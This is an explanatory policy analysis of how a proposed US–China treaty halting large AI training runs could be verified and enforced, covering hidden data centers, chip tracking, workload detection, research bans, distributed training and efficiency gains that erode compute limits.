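Electricity use can also help reveal hidden data centers. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night, and few buildings use that much. Some factories do, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting places like aluminum smelters to check that nobody has turned them into data centers.

Satellites can spot the cooling equipment at large data centers. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. With 1,000 H100s, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have air conditioners of the kind it would need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts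 and missed all four smaller ones.

The best source of information about small sites may be the people who wire the buildings, install the cooling and repair the servers. The treaty would protect anyone who reported a hidden cluster and offer asylum to them and their families. Police could pose as chip dealers, and governments could buy up spare chips, including broken but repairable ones.

A member could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look very suspicious but would not show what was in the building.

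### How many chips could stay hidden

The drafters expect that a data center with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 relatively easy. They don't know how hard it would be to find one with 1,000, and they think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They agree that investigators could find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but they couldn't rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

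A developer with 10,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, and one with 320 could do it in 90 days. If one project had all the missing chips, governments could lose track of only 320 of the world's roughly 43 million H100-equivalents, or about one in 134,000, before a 90-day run became possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

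The treaty probably couldn't guarantee that no training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but it would have a much better chance of stopping runs at the present frontier. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days takes about 1.6 million H100s, and nobody has a good way to hide a site that size.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the foundry through packaging and assembly to a declared data center. A factory that didn't allow this would have to stop making AI chips. Members could usually sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need approval from both the United States and China. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither the chips nor the machines.

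The plan would need Taiwan's cooperation because TSMC makes most of the chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under a separate arrangement. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part to work for years, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. It would depend less on ASML's monopoly than export controls do. If China learned to print advanced chips on its own machines, inspectors could watch those factories too, as long as China stayed in the treaty. But the treaty would restrict research on better ways to make AI chips, so China would have to accept that its chip industry might stay behind Taiwan's indefinitely.

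### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would have to tell forbidden training from permitted work such as answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews dozens of methods and estimates how soon each could be ready.

One of the most promising ways to prevent large training runs is to slow the links between groups of chips. Suppose inspectors divide a data center into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. A group that answers questions sends out only text, which needs very little capacity. Groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging gradients, the adjustments to the model's parameters that each group calculates from its share of the data. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange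 is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours over a link limited to 10 megabytes per second. A training run with 10,000 exchanges would take over six years.

Inspectors could set this up with existing network equipment and guard it with cameras, without seeing anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think it could be ready within a year. It would hamper models that work with images or video, because they need more data. It also wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because one group of 128 H100s could reach that by itself in about seven and a half months.

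A second method is to repeat parts of a training run. The operator would record everything needed to reproduce the run, including the data and the copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector would rerun a few randomly chosen parts on other computers and check that the results matched. Both countries would have to trust those computers with some of their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take one to five years to develop.

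Repeating the declared work doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so the operator would also have to account for almost all of their time. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP would use only about a third of 1% of its capacity. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run reported as 10^25 FLOP might really take 1.5 × 10^25, a difference more than large enough to hide the illegal run.

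Inspectors could also use the power, temperature and activity readings that Nvidia's chips already report. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chips. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. But the method works only if the owner can't falsify the readings, and a foreign inspector can't be sure of that with current chips.

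Inspectors could attach their own sensors instead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference, training hidden within declared inference, and work unrelated to AI. Sensors would be more reliable if inspectors could first read the code for an approved task and record the chip's normal behavior while the task ran. Later they would only have to check that the behavior hadn't changed.

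If governments gave them enough access, inspectors could do much of this now by counting chips, installing cameras, slowing down network links and reading code. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off. Without better methods, more useful work would have to stop, but the treaty could still be enforced at sites that inspectors know about.

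A ban on training also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 the drafters thought those models probably could not speed up the development of superintelligence by much. That is harder to believe now that AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research. Inspectors might have to check how models were being used, for example with software that scans users' requests and the models' answers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that such checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

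### The ban on research

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, so that runs below the limit don't become more dangerous each year. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. Governments could interview these researchers and track where they work. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as an international center did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the field.

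This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could make progress unnoticed. It would also meet strong legal resistance. US law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret even when private citizens work it out themselves. The government once tried to stop a magazine from publishing such information but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech.

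### Would the United States stop its own companies?

Most of the leading AI projects are American, so a halt would have to stop them too. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are a good argument for a treaty over a one-sided pause. They also explain why Washington is reluctant, since it would give up a lead it has spent four years trying to protect.

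On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

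The Anthropic order is good evidence that Washington can act against a leading American developer under existing law, even when doing so loses the company business. It is much weaker evidence that Washington could stop training. Withdrawing a model doesn't delete it or turn off the chips that trained it. Export controls apply to transfers, so they are an awkward way to stop a training run inside a company's own American data center. However, US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, which might give officials some power over companies with foreign employees. The order also affected two models from one company for 19 days, whereas the treaty would stop large training runs at every company for years or decades.

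### Enforcement by force or sabotage

If there were credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence, members of the treaty would normally try sanctions and other pressure first. As a last resort, the treaty would allow them to sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave the treaty only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters.

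The MIRI treaty puts into legal text an idea that Yudkowsky had proposed in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs and said that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was writing about governments enforcing an international agreement against a country outside it, though critics often describe this as a call for lawless violence.

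Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that deterrence can work without a treaty. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects, with cyberattacks if possible and physical attacks if necessary. Knowing this, no country would try to gain such a lead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already roughly in this position.

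If the United States and China each threatened to sabotage the other's dangerous AI projects, China's threat would restrain the United States without Washington having to limit its own projects. But each side would have to know how close the other was to a dangerous AI, and software improvements are hard to detect from outside. Without an agreed limit, one government might attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous one. Sabotage may also only delay a project, because the developer can repair the damage and continue from a saved copy of the model.

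The treaty would reduce these problems by setting a numerical limit and requiring inspections to check compliance. It would also require the chips to be gathered in known places, partly because this would make them easier to destroy if a member broke the rules.

Another difficulty is that the threat of force would be most believable against the countries least likely to build a dangerous AI. The proposal's examples of force are the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China have both nuclear weapons and nearly all of the largest AI projects.

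### Political will

Scher and colleagues agree that the United States and China aren't worried enough to sign, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since no government would knowingly accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. They also suggest taking easier steps before the ban. The two governments could start with a hotline, for example, and later share the locations of their data centers and announce large training runs in advance.

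The response to risky virus research is a reason to doubt that the two governments would agree to a ban even if they understood the danger. The early steps would still be worthwhile without a ban, because a government that knows where the chips are can act much faster in an emergency. Waiting makes the full treaty harder, since there will be more chips to find and more capable models already in use.

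### Abuse of power

The agreement would let two governments, one of them already authoritarian, decide who could own large amounts of AI hardware. They would monitor researchers and might be able to switch off other countries' data centers. Either could veto changes that the rest of the world wanted.

The drafters concede that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and they would define the treaty's powers narrowly. This is a strong reply for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from something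 that may never happen.

### A rush when the controls end

If the treaty collapsed, the chips would still be there. A country with a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could complete a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about five weeks. Each government would know the others could do the same, so all would have a reason to start immediately. If chip production and research had continued during the halt, the first new models might be far more capable than any before.

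To guard against this, the treaty's executive council could limit how many AI chips factories made each year, and the research ban would keep better methods from piling up unused. The drafters also mention stronger measures they left out, such as off switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Ideally, the controls would end only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems, and governments could then lift them gradually.

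None of this would help much if a major power withdrew and kept its chips. Dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, because Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would also lose the AI services they already use, and they are optimistic that inspections backed by a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

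## Training with scattered hardware and more efficient methods

The draft US–China agreement relies on two facts about AI training that may not last. Developers train large models in large data centers, which inspectors can find, and models trained with little compute can't do much. But some groups now use distributed training, which links machines in many places over ordinary internet connections. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. So far, these efficiency gains are a much bigger problem for chip controls than distributed training.

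### How to train a model over the internet

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text, then combine their gradients before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over a home internet connection would take about 5,000 years, because each of the about 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

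The usual solution is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which researchers published in 2023, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains alone for many steps on its own data. It then shares only the total change:

site's update = starting parameters − parameters after training alone

new model = starting parameters − step size × average of the sites' updates

Every site switches to the new model and repeats the process. If the sites train alone for 500 steps at a time, they send 500 times less data, and the DiLoCo paper found that this reduced the model's performance only slightly.

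But the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in a single data center to produce an equally good model.

Sites can also compress their updates. A newer method, SparseLoCo, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It uses 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter instead of the usual 32, or 146 times less data. Each site saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so small changes eventually get through.

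### The largest runs so far

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The run processed a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates, so their chips were working 82% of the time.

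The largest run reported in 2026, by total compute, is Covenant-72B. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Up to 20 participants contributed at once, each with at least eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. The average was about 17 participants, or 135 chips, equivalent to some 320 H100s.

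Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants did. A blockchain-based system rewarded them for useful work, which it judged by checking whether a sample of their updates improved the model. SparseLoCo reduced each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds. Their chips were therefore working about 94% of the time, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

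Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data center in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, compared with Llama's 65.6%, but did worse on two tests of common sense. This is a decent result for a model trained on about half as many tokens. The comparison doesn't show that scattering the hardware didn't hurt performance, because the two models also learned from different data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

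In both of these runs, every site had to hold the whole model, so people with a single graphics card could not take part. Other groups split the model itself, so that each machine handles a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Agora* (2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026 on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and reports that the run was 63% as efficient as a comparable run in one place.

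The distributed run with the most parameters was only a demonstration. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older Nvidia A100s in five American data centers. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of a normal data center, but the team stopped after two days because of the cost. By then the model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as many as Covenant-72B.

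| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Total FLOP | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | Chips working 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 135 B200s on average | 4.8 × 10^23 | Chips working 94% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 3 × 10^22 | 63% of a comparable centralized run |
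| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10^20 | 65% of data center speed |

Covenant-72B used somewhat more compute than GPT-3 did in 2020. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use about 10,000 times as much.

### How far distributed training could grow

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the eightfold increase from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B took about 15 months, which is about fivefold a year, roughly the same rate as the frontier. At that rate distributed training would never catch up, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

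Epoch AI thinks internet speeds won't limit distributed training anytime soon, because developers have yet to combine all the known ways of reducing traffic. The harder problem is getting enough chips. Epoch AI makes two comparisons:

- Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, borrowed people's computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
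- The machines that run the Bitcoin network are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data center, which could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes from these that distributed runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025, but that they probably won't reach the frontier this decade. Even a run of the size suggested by the Bitcoin comparison would be smaller than the largest runs of late 2026. But the lower figure, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is 20 times the limit in the draft US–China agreement.

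Large AI companies may also spread a training run over several sites because no single location can supply enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community projects that pool machines over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would still be enormous, so inspectors would have little trouble finding it.

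### What scattered hardware changes for inspectors

Distributed training doesn't reduce the number of chips a project needs. If anything, the project needs more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. Controls on chip sales therefore work about as well against a distributed project as against any other. The distributed training of Covenant-72B, for example, depended on B200s, which Nvidia needs a license to sell to China.

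The draft treaty would also cover projects like Covenant-72B. Each participant's eight B200s are equivalent to about 19 H100s, which is above the treaty's limit of 16, so each participant would have had to move its server to a declared facility. Consumer graphics cards would stay below the limit, but they are slow. At the speed of the Pluralis-8B run, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about three and a half years. These projects also recruit participants publicly. If a government banned them, the organizers would have to find thousands of people who were willing to break the law and wouldn't report the project to the police.

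A government that wanted to cheat could put its own chips in many small buildings instead of relying on volunteers. Scher and Thiergart expect secret training under a treaty to look like this, and warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out one large run together. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onward because a search for suspicious data centers might miss small sites.

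Compressed updates also weaken the plan to slow the links between groups of chips at declared sites. At 10 megabytes per second, compression like Covenant-72B's could cut an exchange from more than five hours to under five minutes, although each group would also have to receive the others' updates. Inspectors would probably need a much lower speed limit, which should still leave enough capacity for answering questions in text.

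### How fast a compute limit loses its effect

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a limit of T FLOP allows whatever a larger amount allows today:

today's equivalent = T × g^t

If training becomes three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then after four years an unchanged legal limit of 10^24 FLOP will allow people to train models as capable as those that take 10^24 × 3^4, or about 8 × 10^25, FLOP today.

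Researchers usually measure g by using models' release dates, training compute and test scores to calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several measurements. In one, based on 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. Another is based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the estimate of g is 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

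Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. It also finds that published estimates for the early stage of training range from 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. It estimates 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method, and predicts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

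| g | Basis | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after four years | Years until it is worth 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | Price of running open models, low end | 6 × 10^24 | 20 |
| 3.22 | Price of running open models, central estimate | 1 × 10^26 | 7 |
| 6.75 | Price of running open models, high end | 2 × 10^27 | 4.5 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 × 10^28 | 3.7 |
| 20 | MIRI's prediction | 2 × 10^29 | 2.8 |

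The last column shows how long someone who obeyed the limit would need to match the largest training runs of late 2026. The time ranges from under three years to about twenty, so a treaty should not rely on a single value of g.

Part of the disagreement is about data. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute.

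If a treaty stopped anyone from training stronger teachers, this source of progress should eventually run out. But the best existing models were trained with thousands of times more compute than the treaty would allow, so smaller models could learn a lot from them first. The high estimates of g may therefore be about right for the first few years of a halt and too high after that.

Even a small organization can now exceed the treaty's limit. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project with ten full-time employees, began training a 535-billion-parameter model. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and should take about three months and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At $3.5 million each, the racks would cost less than $40 million.

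Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one of the Marin project's newer training recipes is 6.7 times faster than its previous one in theory, and 3.6 times faster in practice on the Google chips the project used. The new recipe uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Marin publishes its code, data recipes and failed experiments while it works, so other developers can adopt its improvements almost immediately.

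### Improvements that only help large models

A compute limit would hold up better if the biggest improvements in efficiency only worked in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives some evidence that they do. By an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper examines which inventions were responsible.

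Researchers trained small transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) and replaced modern components with older ones to measure how much more compute the models needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency for small models.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and the gap kept growing with scale. A change in how developers balance model size against the amount of training text also helped large models more than small ones. Extrapolating to the largest typical runs of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, measured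 on a logarithmic scale, to this change and the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

If that is right, much of what looks like steady progress in methods came from using more compute. A gain of less than 100 times over 11 years averages less than about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, after four years a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could get only the results that now take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that better methods have helped developers with the most compute more than smaller ones.

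This supports a very low limit more than the one in the draft treaty, which is 10^24 FLOP. The small models in these experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of what the treaty allows. The extrapolation stops at about 10^23 FLOP, which is also below the limit, so a developer who obeyed the treaty could already use nearly all the gains that the study found. Only future inventions that work best above the limit would be out of reach.

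The extrapolation is also uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, it extends the results by about five powers of ten, and the study provides little evidence about better data or the later stages of training. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply g is about 2.2 at 10^23 FLOP. With that value, the treaty's limit would be equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after four years.

### How much compute researchers need

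A limit on compute might also slow the invention of better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta or DeepSeek had used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow research dramatically.

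The draft treaty lets people keep twice that many H100s without inspection. A researcher may need more compute than Barnett's figures suggest, since many ideas fail before one works. Some ideas also work in small models but not in large ones, and a cap would prevent researchers from finding out which. Barnett found that the compute used for innovations that needed a substantial amount had been doubling every year, so a cap may block more of them over time.

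But researchers are getting better at learning from small experiments. Before its main run, Marin trained four smaller models with about 1% of that run's compute and found a problem that might have ruined it. Hall says Marin can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. At that ratio, a run of 3 × 10^21 FLOP could show whether a method would work at about 10^24 FLOP.

Barnett's results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may be able to invent a method on eight chips even if it only becomes valuable on 100,000. In that case, a cap would delay most of the benefit without stopping the invention, and the benefit would arrive quickly if the cap ended.

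### Compute spent on running models

A limit on training compute doesn't restrict how much compute people use to run the finished model. Running a model for longer can make it more capable, because it can reason through more steps, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a developer might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by training one with 10^24 and spending more compute on each answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The method probably works best in areas like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

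Software that lets a model use tools, remember its work and pursue a task for days can also make it more capable without further training. Developers can shrink some models to fit on consumer hardware. Ansari finds that the European Union's threshold, the former American one and comparable British guidance all leave out the compute used to run models.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. Marin's new model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 5 × 10^10 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody would inspect under the draft treaty, could produce about 35,000 tokens a second even if the chips achieved only 10% of their top speed. That is enough for 700 copies of the model, each producing text much faster than a person can read.

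Developers can also more easily scatter the part of training in which a model generates answers that they then reward, because computers in different places can generate answers separately. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, and used four times as much compute to generate answers as to update the model.

Chip controls still have some effect, because each copy of a model needs hardware. A country with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies. A government could also regulate the companies that run models. Ansari examines 20 methods for doing this. Fifteen use technology that companies have already deployed, but none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

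### Holding back the frontier or a fixed level of danger

Efficiency gains don't do much to help a rival catch up with the leader, because both sides can use better methods and the side with more chips may benefit more. Distributed training is also unlikely to close the gap this decade. A chokepoint can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier for as long as it prevents the rival from getting most of the best chips. For China, that may last until it can mass-produce advanced chips on its own chipmaking machines.

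A fixed level of danger is different, because a project only has to reach it once. Suppose a dangerous model would take D FLOP with today's methods, and a project can use P FLOP. If P stays the same, the time until the project can build the model is:

years = log(D ÷ P) ÷ log(g)

D is unknown. If it is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, ten times the compute of the largest runs of late 2026, a project limited to 10^24 FLOP would reach the equivalent of D in about 27 years if g is 1.5, ten years if g is 3, and under five years if g is 10. A project with 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so it would take under seven years if g is 3 and just over three if g is 10. The actual times could be longer, because g may fall as researchers run out of easy improvements, or shorter, if D is lower or the project finds more chips.

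Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but regulators have so far faced pressure to raise it. Ansari notes that one group of researchers wants the European Union to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold makes sense for a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, but not for a halt.

Inspectors would eventually be unable to enforce a falling limit. If g is 3, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^22 after four years, and four H100s could do a run that size in 90 days. If g is 10, it would have to fall to 10^20, which a single H100 can do in three days. At these rates, chip controls could sustain a halt for several years, but a halt lasting decades would also require slowing the research that makes training more efficient.
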